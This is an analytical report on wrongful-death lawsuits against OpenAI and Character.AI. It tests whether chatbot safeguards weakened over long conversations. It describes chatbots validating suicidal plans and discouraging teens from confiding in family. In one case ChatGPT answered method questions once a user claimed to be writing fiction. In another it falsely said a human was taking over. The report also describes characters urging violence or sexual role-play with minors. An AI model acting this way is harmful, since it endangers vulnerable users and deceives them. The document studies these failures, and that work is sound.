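His last exchange with ChatGPT does show that earlier material influenced the replies, because ChatGPT mentioned that he had named a day in August for his suicide. The date could have come from the same conversation or from memory. It may have made the danger that night look less immediate, although this is only a guess. If the guess is right, one misleading fact led ChatGPT to misjudge the danger, and that could have happened in a conversation of any length.

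### Adam's condition and his questions

Between December and the end of March, Adam went from having suicidal thoughts to having made three attempts, and from asking about methods in general to asking whether a particular arrangement would work.

The type of question strongly affects how a chatbot answers, even without a long conversation. On the day the Raines sued, a psychiatric journal published a study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by the research organization RAND (Fortune, 2025). The researchers asked each chatbot separate questions about suicide. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Yet it tended to avoid direct answers to questions about getting help, including low-risk ones.

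The study may not have used the version of ChatGPT that Adam used, so its percentage does not apply to his case. But it suggests that asking more high-risk questions in spring than in winter could by itself have produced a run of dangerous answers. If that explains the decline in safety, the decline should shrink or disappear in a comparison of answers to similar messages. The published excerpts contain too few similar messages to test this properly.

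The Raines would object that ChatGPT contributed to the change in Adam's condition. They allege that its replies validated his despair and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. On their account, the early replies made him worse, he then sent more dangerous messages, and those drew more unsafe replies. OpenAI could then bear responsibility for the outcome even if the length of the conversations did not itself make the replies less safe. The early and late replies are still not comparable, because Adam's messages had changed.

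### The fictional character

The clearest case of a reply that changed for a reason other than the conversation's length came on March 21, when ChatGPT resisted a specific question about methods until Adam said he was building a character. ChatGPT had been the first to mention fiction. After answering his earlier, general question, it offered help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was there for him too if he had personal reasons.

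Adam sent only one message between the refusal and the answer, and in it he changed the purpose he gave for his request. However long the conversation already was, one message barely lengthened it, so a gradual loss of safeguards is a poor explanation for such an abrupt reversal.

His earlier messages should have made that purpose harder to believe. A stranger who claims to be writing a novel may be telling the truth, but Adam had recently said several times that he would kill himself that night. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had "the full history" of his suicidal thoughts. If so, the model gave that history too little weight. The model may never have received those messages if they were in other conversations.

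An experimenter could separate framing from length by sending the same request with and without the fictional excuse, both in a new conversation and after a long one. If the excuse raised the chance of an unsafe answer equally in both settings, framing would explain the change. If it raised that chance far more after a long conversation, length would matter too. Adam's log contains the request with and without the excuse, but at almost the same conversation length, so it can show only the effect of framing.

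The Raines blame OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's readiness to believe users. They allege that the company, in its hurry to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they intended. The May draft does tell the model to assume best intentions, but it also tells it to ask clarifying questions when a request is unclear. It is the February 2025 text that forbids asking about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, in a section on illicit behavior. The separate section on self-harm contains no exception for fiction, so ChatGPT's answer on March 21 seems to have broken the published rules.

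Framing cannot explain the last night, when Adam made his purpose clear and ChatGPT still confirmed that his preparations could work.

### OpenAI's causal defenses

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed other causes for Adam's death. Most of these defenses concern why he died and are only indirectly relevant to ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI points first to Adam's history of suicidal thoughts. He told ChatGPT that he had had them repeatedly "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT", according to the filing quoted by Bloomberg Law. His parents' own complaint includes a message in which he dated them to about age 11. Their legal claim is that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death, which allows for other causes, and that OpenAI should have foreseen that vulnerable teenagers would use it. Because this history predates every conversation, it cannot explain why the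 replies would get worse between December and April.

The medication is different because the dose may have changed during those months. Adam told ChatGPT that he had increased his dose of a drug and that it "worsened his depression and made him suicidal", according to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. OpenAI added that the drug carries a black box warning, the most serious warning on American prescription labels, about suicidal thoughts in adolescents. If the increase fell between December and April, it could have changed what he wrote and therefore what ChatGPT replied. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, does not address the medication separately in the statements quoted in news reports, but the "substantial factor" argument would apply to it too.

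OpenAI also argues that Adam obtained information about suicide from other sources, which might explain why his questions became more specific. The Raines' best reply is the allegation in their complaint that he died by the same method ChatGPT had described to him and validated. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that Edelson blames "months of encouragement from ChatGPT", a harm that does not depend on where Adam first read about methods.

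Only the accusation that Adam circumvented the safeguards concerns how ChatGPT came to give its replies. OpenAI argues that he broke its terms of use, which prohibit bypassing safety measures, and that its FAQ page warns people not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. Edelson answered that Adam was "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The March 21 exchange partly supports both sides, because Adam gave a false excuse but ChatGPT had brought up fiction first.

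Edelson's strongest point, quoted in The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case*, is that OpenAI has "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". Adam had stopped pretending by then, so bypassing the safety measures does not explain ChatGPT's replies.

### Decay or deliberate removal

The Raines argue both that ChatGPT's safeguards decay in long conversations and that OpenAI removed safeguards on purpose. Both can contribute to the same death, but only the removal would also make short conversations less safe.

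Suppose Adam had opened a new conversation in March 2025, with memory switched off, and asked about suicide methods in his first message. If the only problem was that safety decayed over long conversations, ChatGPT should have refused and referred him to help. If OpenAI had removed the safeguard in February, ChatGPT should have answered. A long conversation in January should have produced unsafe replies if decay was the problem, but not if the problem was the safeguard's later removal.

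The complaint contains evidence for each theory. The Raines allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning "even in a first exchange", which favors removal, but they give no date or example. They also cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o did perfectly on single requests for self-harm instructions and worse in longer exchanges, which favors decay. If OpenAI had simply removed the safeguard, GPT-4o should have failed on the single requests too.

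OpenAI's account also supports the view that safeguards decayed over the course of the conversations. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI conceded that safeguards can weaken and wrote that it trains ChatGPT not to comply when users want to hurt themselves and to steer them toward help. Under the February rules, the model was also not supposed to let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles, so a model that drifts over a long conversation is failing to follow those rules. But an unintended failure is also easier for OpenAI to defend than a deliberate choice.

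The Raines connect the two theories in what they call a "feedback loop", in which an instruction never to quit keeps the conversation going and the safeguards weaken as it gets longer. This is plausible, but the claim that safeguards weaken with length needs its own evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Length effect | Same message, same model: worse replies later in a conversation | No message counts; conversation boundaries unknown |
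| May 2024 rules | Poor replies throughout Adam's use, with no decline | Poor replies from December, but a worse final week |
| February 2025 rules | A step after the change, even in short conversations | Method discussions already in January; no figures for February |
| Model updates | A step at each update, for many users at once | Updates in January and March; effect on crisis responses unknown |
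| Growing memory | Different replies to the first message of a new conversation | Memory on; effect unknown |
| Worse condition, more specific questions | Little or no decline among similar messages | Both changed; too few similar messages to compare |
| Fictional framing | A sudden change when the stated purpose changes | Fits March 21; does not fit April 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts before ChatGPT | No change over the seven months | Both sides accept the history; it cannot explain a decline |

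## The Character.AI suits: were there safeguards to lose?

A safeguard can weaken over a conversation only if it works at the start. ChatGPT gave Adam Raine dozens of crisis referrals, so it makes sense to ask whether they became rarer. It is less clear that Character.AI had a safeguard to weaken. The app had no automatic crisis message until about October 2024, after the two teenagers in its best-known death cases had died.

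### Characters, personas and separate chats

Character.AI offers millions of characters, while ChatGPT presents one assistant. Users have made almost all of the characters, according to company spokesperson Cassie Lawrence in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). Garcia (2024) describes how the characters work in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*. The maker enters a name, a description, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. The company's language model then writes everything the character says after the greeting. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which tells the model who the character is supposed to be talking to.

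A Character.AI user can start with the kind of intimate or permissive history that a ChatGPT user needs many messages to build, because the sample dialogue presumably reaches the model before the user's first message. Crisis referrals also fit badly into role-play, since a model playing a queen from a medieval fantasy has to drop the role the user came for to recommend a hotline.

But the definition does not fully control the replies. Garcia's lawyers made a test character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone, and she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. They told another character never to curse, and it listed curse words as soon as the tester asked. In a new chat, the same character hesitated before listing some. The lawyers argued that the company, rather than a character's maker, controls the character. The two answers about cursing also show how much replies can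 vary from one chat to the next, which makes any single excerpt hard to interpret.

Each chat has its own history, and a heavy user may have dozens of chats, so someone who used the app for months may never have had a very long conversation with any one character.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. He had used it for ten and a half months when he died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, that October.

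Garcia describes a dependence that grew quickly. By May or June 2023 Sewell had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and by August he was having serious problems in class. Late that year he began using his snack money to pay $9.99 a month for the premium version. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices, and once used his mother's computer to open a new account. He saw a therapist five times in November and December. The therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. This suggests that he used the app more intensely over time, but Garcia gives no hours or messages per day, so nobody can plot the increase as they can for Adam using the Raines' figures.

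She also doesn't date Sewell's first mention of suicide. The earliest exchange with any date is from "sometime in 2023". Sewell said repeatedly that he wanted to take his life, and according to Garcia the character ignored this and turned the conversation sexual.

In another chat, a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* kept returning to suicide after Sewell had raised it. The character asked whether he had a plan, which a crisis counselor might also ask. He answered that he was considering something but did not know whether it would work. The character replied that this was "not a reason not to go through with it".

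In a third, less bleak exchange, Sewell promised Daenerys that he would "keep living" for her and asked her not to hurt herself either, according to Garcia's amended complaint, as quoted in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). His wording suggests that the character had just asked him not to harm himself. If so, the model could generate a plea for him to stay alive, but it did so in character, and the quoted lines contain no referral.

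Sewell's parents confiscated his phone on February 23, after trouble at school. He found it five days later and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come "as soon as possible". He asked what would happen if he came home right now. The character answered, "please do my sweet king", and he died moments later.

Those last messages do not mention death, so a model that received only them could have treated them as ordinary role-play. If it also received his earlier messages about suicide, it had good reason to treat the last ones as a sign of danger. It is unclear whether the earlier messages were in the same chat.

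None of this shows that safeguards weakened over time. Garcia alleges that the company failed to offer help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts, but she doesn't quote an early reply that referred him to help and later ones that didn't. Her side's tests are also evidence against conversation length as the main explanation. Sewell's aunt tried the app after his death and, Garcia writes, "had the same experience". In June 2024 a tester posing as a minor told a character, "I don't want to be here anymore", and the character invited the tester to come to its reality. Garcia's lawyers chose which tests to present, but they estimated that their own testing took about two hours in total. If a new account can get such replies within that time, months of use are not needed to explain them.

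Even the surviving chats may not show what the chatbot originally wrote. Garcia believes users can edit a character's reply, after which the word "edited" appears below it. Some of Sewell's chats carry that label, and she cannot tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful. If the software sends the edited version back to the model, the edit also changes the text the model continues from.

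### The warnings, before and after

While Sewell used the app, it displayed a line in small type: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" This disclaimer about fiction offers no help to someone in danger.

Lawrence confirmed to The Washington Post that Character.AI first added a crisis pop-up around October 2024, roughly two years after launch. That timing is probably the most reliable fact in any of the Character.AI suits, because it comes from the defendant and does not make the company look good. The company announced the pop-up one day after Garcia sued. It directs people who use phrases related to self-harm or suicide to a national crisis line.

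Conversation length should affect this kind of pop-up less than it affects a referral the model writes. If the software checks each message for certain phrases, the five-hundredth message gets the same check as the first. But people in role-play may not use those phrases. Sewell's last messages were about going home, so the later pop-up might well have missed them.

The early pop-up also seems to have worked poorly. *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (A.F. and A.R., 2024), filed by parents in Texas, cites tests that the news site Futurism published a week after Garcia sued. The testers could often discuss suicide openly without seeing the pop-up, and they could ignore it when it appeared. By early November the company had replaced its disclaimer with one stating that the character was not a real person. When a tester asked a character about the new text, it insisted that it was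 "a real person" and suggested that the company might be testing something.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with characters. Reporters for *60 Minutes* then found it easy to lie about their age, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They closed it and kept chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress. By then Character.AI had a safeguard that could in principle weaken over a long conversation, but CBS News does not report whether the link appeared again later in the chat.

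### Juliana Peralta's 55 disclosures

Juliana Peralta, from Thornton, Colorado, downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and died by suicide that November, at age 13. For less than three months, she had confided mainly in Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. Her parents sued in September 2025.

Two news organizations have read about 300 pages of those chats. The conversations began with trouble among friends and difficult classes. Later, by CBS News' count, Juliana told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal. That averages about two disclosures every three days over the whole period. The later rate was probably higher, because the disclosures started only after a run of everyday chats. A higher rate would fit her parents' claim that she disclosed thoughts of self-harm "almost daily".

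Hero's replies were warm and stayed in character. When Juliana wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide letter, Hero told her to stop right there and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." The Washington Post found that Hero kept its optimistic tone as her messages became darker. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told the newspaper that Juliana "didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization".

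In CBS News' *Character AI pushes dangerous content to kids, parents and researchers say*, Juliana's parents say that Hero never gave her resources for getting help. That is true only in a narrow sense, because The Washington Post reports that Hero suggested she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to keep an appointment her mother had made with a therapist. Both count as crisis referrals, though mild ones. The appointment was for about a week after Juliana's death, so the advice to keep it probably came near the end of her chats. If referrals had stopped as she kept using the app, we would not expect one that late.

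Suppose each reply to a disclosure had a 10 percent chance of including a hotline. The probability of 55 replies in a row without one would be 0.9^55, or about 3 in 1,000. This assumes that the replies are independent, which isn't quite right within a single chat. Still, if the parents' account is correct, the chance of a hotline was probably close to zero throughout, so it could hardly have fallen.

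Juliana's chats would allow a better test than anything yet published about Adam Raine's, because the number of disclosures is known and provides the denominator missing in his case. Raters could score the 55 replies without seeing their dates, and researchers could then check whether later replies were less safe than earlier replies to similar messages. Neither news organization has published such an analysis. In the excerpts, Hero's replies stayed much the same while the danger grew, which is a serious failure but not a decline in safety as the conversation got longer.

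Character.AI told The Washington Post before the filing that it could not comment on potential litigation, but that it takes users' safety "very seriously" and has invested substantial resources in it. Google, which the parents also sued, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

### The Texas suit: different characters, different replies

A.F. and A.R. sued in December 2024 on behalf of two living children. A.F.'s son J.F., who has autism, started using the app around April 2023, when he was 15. Within months he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and become aggressive. His mother found the app on his phone that November.

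According to the parents, a character called Shonie first raised self-harm, telling J.F. unprompted that it hurt itself when it was sad. He later began to harm himself. When he planned to show his injuries to his parents so they could help, a character told him that they did not "sound like the type of people to care", and he agreed. Another character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to "call a hotline or something". A third, called Bully Xiao, accused him of wanting attention.

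The parents themselves call these responses "uneven". They complain that the app had no standard warning that would override the characters, so the reply depended on which character J.F. was talking to. That makes the choice of character a confounder. A user who moves from a gentle character to a cruel one will get worse replies in the second month than in the first, even if neither character's behavior changes over time.

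A.F. alleges a change over time. She says the characters first won J.F.'s trust, then convinced him that his family did not love him, and finally suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. But the quoted screenshots come from several characters and show no sequence of dates. They are a fraction of what the parents found, and A.F. says the company holds the rest. A.R. describes no change over time. She alleges that the app exposed her daughter B.R., who used it for almost two years starting at age nine, to sexual content "consistently" and "throughout".

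### A missing safeguard or an eroding one

One of the two safeguards, the automatic pop-up, did not exist when Sewell, Juliana and J.F. had their conversations. The other was the model's tendency to respond cautiously, sometimes by pleading with the user to stay alive or suggesting that they talk to someone. That tendency could have faded over a long chat, but the published excerpts do not show that it did, because almost none is dated and none has a message count.

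| | Sewell Setzer III | Juliana Peralta | J.F. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of use | 10½ months | Under 3 months | About 7 months |
| Known disclosures of suicidal thoughts | Several, no count | 55 | At least one |
| Automatic crisis pop-up | Did not exist | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| Referrals by characters | None quoted | Tell people; see the therapist | One mention of a hotline |
| Alleged change over time | Growing dependence | Darker messages, same tone | Trust, then isolation, then talk of violence |

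Most of the change the families describe was in the children. Dependence makes a person send more messages, which can produce an exposure effect. Garcia (2025) makes a similar claim about why conversations become long. In her written Senate testimony, she accused the companies of designing chatbots to hook children, partly by "encouraging long conversations".

Changes in the chatbot's replies are more likely to show up in sexual content. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the firm that represents the families, describes a New York girl it calls Nina. As she spent more time on the app, the firm writes, the characters "began to engage in sexually explicit role play". She attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, and survived. The firm links the change to how much time she spent on the app, but gives no detail about any single chat.

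One of Garcia's tests comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. In August 2024, a tester with an account for a 13-year-old talked to a character called CEO. The tester wrote only 80 words, such as "What's wrong?" and "I missed you, dad", while the character wrote 4,135. The conversation still moved from a scene between a parent and child to sexual abuse. The tester's messages can't explain much of that shift. By the end, the model had written about 98 percent of the conversation, so it may have been building on its earlier replies. That would be a real effect of a growing conversation, but the evidence is one test by lawyers with a case to prove, and romantic stories usually escalate anyway. The test also provides little evidence about crisis responses. The company's content filter, which screens the characters' replies, intervened eight times during the session, so at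 least one safeguard became more active as the material got worse.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

The company first argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred Garcia's entire suit and that the app was not a product. These defenses did not require it to answer the factual claims. According to the Free Speech Center, the company's lawyers warned that ruling otherwise could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. The center also quotes the company as saying that it cares "deeply" about users' safety.

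Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead on May 21, 2025. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she took Garcia's allegations as true, including the claim that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the model's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also let claims proceed that Google had supplied a component of the app and had aided the company's wrongdoing. She left open whether the court had jurisdiction over the two founders. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

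Judge Conway's ruling on products has the most bearing on safeguards. She held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A missing pop-up or age check easily counts as a defect, while Daenerys's last reply to Sewell looks more like expression. Plaintiffs therefore have more reason to stress features the app never had than to show that replies deteriorated. Conway did not decide whether a gradual weakening of the model's replies would be a defect or expression. Her decision also does not bind Judge Schulman in San Francisco, who has to decide for himself whether ChatGPT is a product.

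### What the settlements leave behind

No jury will hear Garcia's case unless her settlement falls through. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases, probably the Texas suit, Nina's suit and the two Colorado suits. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reported that the filings came from Florida, Texas, New York and Colorado. The documents did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

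No court has tested either side's case, so the settlements don't establish whether the characters caused these deaths or whether their replies became less safe. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of a large verdict.

For the question of length, the larger loss is access to the company's data. Documents that the parties exchange in discovery usually stay private unless someone files them in court, and once a case settles, nobody has a reason to file more. The company's records could probably show when Sewell first mentioned suicide, how many messages came before that, and what the edited replies originally said. Families cannot easily supply the missing records. A.F. and A.R. allege that users have great difficulty downloading their chat histories and that the histories do not always survive product upgrades. The public has only excerpts, a full transcript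 of one conversation between Sewell and Daenerys that Garcia attached to her complaint, and journalists' descriptions of Juliana's 300 pages.

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) is a suit against the company and its founders that Attorney General Russell Coleman filed in state court in January 2026. The families' agreements do not settle that case. If it reaches discovery, the state could still ask for records covering many users, including those whose conversations ended without harm.

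## Shamblin and Nelson: hours in one night, and many months of use

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide on July 25, 2025, at the end of a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four and a half hours. His parents attached the transcript, with the time of every message, to their complaint against OpenAI. Among the death cases, it is the best public record of the length of a single conversation, because a reader can count the messages before each reply.

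Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025, after asking ChatGPT about drugs over about 18 months. ChatGPT refused at first and later gave advice, the clearest change from refusal to assistance reported in any of the suits. But only excerpts from his chats are public, and OpenAI changed the model during those months.

### Zane Shamblin's first 20 months with ChatGPT

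Zane first used ChatGPT on October 3, 2023, for a computer science exercise. The next month he asked how it was going, and ChatGPT answered that it was "just a computer program" without feelings. His parents use this exchange as a baseline in their amended complaint of November 2025. Lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project and two other firms prepared the complaint.

The Shamblins blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, but the replies they quote began to change before that. In January 2024, Zane told ChatGPT that he struggled with overthinking and kept putting off therapy. ChatGPT sensibly encouraged him to go, but it wrote in lowercase and called it "cool" that his father was supportive. Zane wrote in much the same style, so ChatGPT may have been copying him. By Halloween it was using slang and deliberate misspellings, and by December 27 it greeted him with a nickname.

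The family dates the main shift to late 2024, at least five months after GPT-4o launched, and attributes it to the model's humanlike manner and memory feature. A later update, the growing store of saved facts or Zane's own way of writing could explain the shift just as well as the new model. The Shamblins do not identify the model version behind any particular reply, and the transcript does not include it.

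Zane became anxious and depressed toward the end of 2024, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants that December. By June 2025 he had finished his master's degree but had not applied for any jobs, and he was hiding this from his parents.

The family's only figure for how much Zane used ChatGPT probably describes a different chatbot. They allege that he told ChatGPT he had been using AI apps from "11 am to 3 am" every day, and CNN repeated the figure. In the transcript, he writes that he spent those hours on "one chat site", making up role-play stories, and his later messages make it fairly clear that this site was not ChatGPT. He did use ChatGPT heavily and mentions thousands of messages, but nobody has published a daily count. The other site may also have affected his state of mind in his last month.

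### Referrals in June and early July

On May 31, 2025, Zane started a conversation that he kept returning to until July 4. On June 2, apparently in the same conversation, he wrote that he had thought about "the other way out" every day for about two months. In *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, the CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera describe ChatGPT's answer as a long message that affirmed his right to be angry and tired and, deep in the text, encouraged him to call the 988 crisis line.

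The Shamblins count two mentions of the hotline in almost four hours of discussion. By their account, ChatGPT gave no referral when Zane wrote that just surviving was exhausting, but gave the hotline again when he wondered whether he would take a practical step toward suicide. As in Adam Raine's chats, ChatGPT seems to have been more likely to give a referral in response to concrete danger than to a description of feelings, and the referrals did not simply fade over those hours.

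Over the following weeks, ChatGPT repeatedly supported Zane's withdrawal from his family. On June 17, police broke down his door during a welfare check his parents had requested. The next day, ChatGPT told him he did not owe his parents "immediacy" in answering their texts. On July 4, it offered to help him write a short message to his siblings, which is a weak referral to people he trusted, but it also called his isolation a "lifeboat".

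In the same conversation, after Zane wrote about giving himself permission not to exist, ChatGPT falsely told him that a trained human was taking over. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it could not and that the message appeared automatically "when stuff gets real heavy".

### The last conversation, hour by hour

Zane opened a new conversation at 11:36 p.m. on July 24. He sent 91 messages before it ended at 4:11 a.m., and about 15 of them look like edited versions of the previous message.

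| Time | Messages from Zane | What he disclosed | How ChatGPT replied | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:36 p.m. to midnight | 13 | A hint in the fifth message; "callin it quits" in the last | Offered company; did not ask what he meant | No |
| Midnight to 1 a.m. | 19 | A goodbye note; these might be his final words | Praised the note; wrote that it would not try to pull him back | No |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | 19 | His preparations, and when he planned to act | Suggested once that he could wait; then accepted his decision | No |
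| 2 to 3 a.m. | 17 | That he was close to acting | Described him as calm and ready | No |
| 3 to 4 a.m. | 17 | Messages for his family; a first goodbye | Asked if he was ready; said goodbye | No |
| 4:08 to 4:11 a.m. | 6 | The same goodbye, repeated | Five crisis messages, then a farewell | Once |

Zane first signaled his intent about three minutes into the conversation. ChatGPT asked whether he was still staring into the "abyss", their word for an earlier dark conversation, and he answered that he was about to jump in. He added "lol", and a reader might have taken the remark as a figure of speech. His 16th message, shortly after midnight, was much clearer because it mentioned his "goodbye note", and ChatGPT complimented him on the writing.

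The Shamblins' summary puts Zane's note, his situation and his plan near the start of the conversation. In the transcript, they emerge over nearly two hours, and ChatGPT had all of this information by 1:33 a.m. The difference matters for judging the early replies, because ChatGPT had less information at 11:40 p.m. than the summary implies.

At least 30 of Zane's first 85 messages referred to his death or his preparations for it. None of ChatGPT's replies to them included a hotline, advice to call someone or a suggestion to get professional help.

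### A late referral or a missing one

Kuznia and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave no hotline number until about four and a half hours into the conversation. The order of events doesn't fit a safeguard that weakened with length. ChatGPT gave no referral at the first hint of intent, which came after only eight messages, and it gave its only hotline number after about 170 messages, or about 150 if the edited ones don't count.

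The comparison with June is also evidence against a simple length effect. On June 2, ChatGPT gave the hotline in a conversation that was probably two days old. On July 24 and 25, it gave no hotline in a conversation that had just begun, even after Zane mentioned a goodbye note. He worded the two disclosures differently, and his joking tone in July may have made the danger harder to recognize. Still, if length were the main problem, ChatGPT should have responded more safely in the new conversation.

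ChatGPT did get worse in one way during the night, because it stopped encouraging Zane to live. For the first two hours, it occasionally gave him a reason to stay alive. At 1:33 a.m. it wrote that he would not be weak for choosing "one more sunrise", although in the same reply it told him, "i'm not here to stop you". He answered that he couldn't go on, and ChatGPT accepted this. It did not encourage him to live for the next two and a half hours. It asked more than once whether he was ready, and when he wrote that he would miss his brother's graduation, it told him this was "just timing".

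This could be a real effect of a growing conversation. By then ChatGPT had written far more of the text than Zane had, and its replies continued the mood of its earlier ones. Zane had asked what else was on the night's "bingo card", and ChatGPT kept inventing new squares for it until after 3 a.m. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, the literary scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) call this habit of accepting and extending whatever the user offers "affirmative narration".

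But the encouragement stopped right after Zane rejected it, and he was also becoming drunker and more certain, so the transcript doesn't show whether the conversation's length was the cause. ChatGPT's replies were also very poor before the decline. At 12:00 a.m., in reply to his 14th message, it had already written that if this was his last night, it was "here for it".

Zane's earlier use of ChatGPT may better explain the missing referral. ChatGPT called him "brodie" in its first reply and recalled details of previous chats when he asked, so months of use had shaped this conversation from the start. That memory should also have made ChatGPT more cautious, since it recalled his guilt about cutting off his family.

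The Shamblins want the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods or self-harm. That remedy would make at least as much sense if the safeguard had been missing from the start as if it had weakened over time.

### Seven versions of one message

Between 3:59 and 4:11 a.m., Zane sent nearly the same goodbye seven times. (The Shamblins count eight, apparently because they include a similar message from 3:54.) ChatGPT answered the first with an affectionate farewell. It answered each of the next five by saying that a human was taking over, and one of those replies included the 988 line. It answered the seventh with another farewell, which ended by telling him to "rest easy".

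Zane was probably editing his message. ChatGPT lets users edit a sent message and get a new reply, and the model then receives the edited version instead of the original. He seems to have done this several times earlier in the night, and ChatGPT's replies never mentioned the repetition.

If Zane was editing his message, all seven versions followed the same conversation, so its length can't explain why ChatGPT replied with two farewells and five crisis messages. The difference must have come from the changed words or from chance. The two versions that got farewells were the only ones in which Zane added nothing after the goodbye, so the wording may well have mattered, but seven replies are too few to be sure. If he was not editing, ChatGPT wrote five crisis messages in a row and went back to a farewell one message later, which length hardly explains either.

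Readers could also draw different conclusions from these replies depending on where the record stops. A transcript ending with the first version would contain no crisis message, while one ending with the sixth would seem to show a safeguard that worked, though very late.

The five crisis messages differ slightly in punctuation, and only one gives the hotline. A fixed pop-up would be identical every time, so the language model probably wrote them. This casts doubt on ChatGPT's July 4 explanation that such messages appear automatically, and a chatbot's account of how it works is weak evidence anyway.

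In a statement to Kuznia and colleagues, OpenAI called Zane's death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognize distress better, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support. OpenAI did not dispute the transcript or explain any particular reply in the statement.

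### Samuel Nelson's first refusal and later advice

Sam Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023, while he was in high school, for homework and computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. His first reported question about drugs was on November 19 of that year. The news site SFGATE described the exchange in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Sam asked how much of a substance to take and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. Four seconds later, ChatGPT replied that it could not provide "information or guidance on using substances" and directed him to a health care professional. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

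This reply was correct by the standard OpenAI later described, but it is less clear that it was the safest one. Sam had given a safety reason for asking, and he got no explanation of the danger.

Particle.news' *Published Chat Logs Show ChatGPT Coached California Teen on Drug Use*, a summary of SFGATE's reporting, describes how ChatGPT's replies shifted over 18 months from refusals to detailed instructions, including one reply that began "Hell yes". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the allegation by Sam's parents that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of substances on the day he died.

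His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and her husband, Angus Scott, filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* on May 12, 2026. They argue that ChatGPT gave advice it was not qualified to give and that Sam would be alive without its flawed programming, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. Their complaint alleges that over time, "ChatGPT became a validator" of harmful behavior, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers allege "several months" of encouragement, which suggests that the worst replies came well into the 18 months.

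Only a few exchanges have a public date:

| Date | Sam's request | Reply | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2023 | How much of a substance to take | Refusal and referral to a professional | Not named; before GPT-4o's launch |
| December 2024 | A numerical answer about a dangerous amount | Not clear from the summary | Not named; after GPT-4o's launch |
| February, probably 2025 | Whether a combination was safe | Warning, after which he reworded the question | Not named |
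| May 31, 2025 | Advice on the day of his death | Recommended a mixture, the parents allege | GPT-4o, according to the parents |

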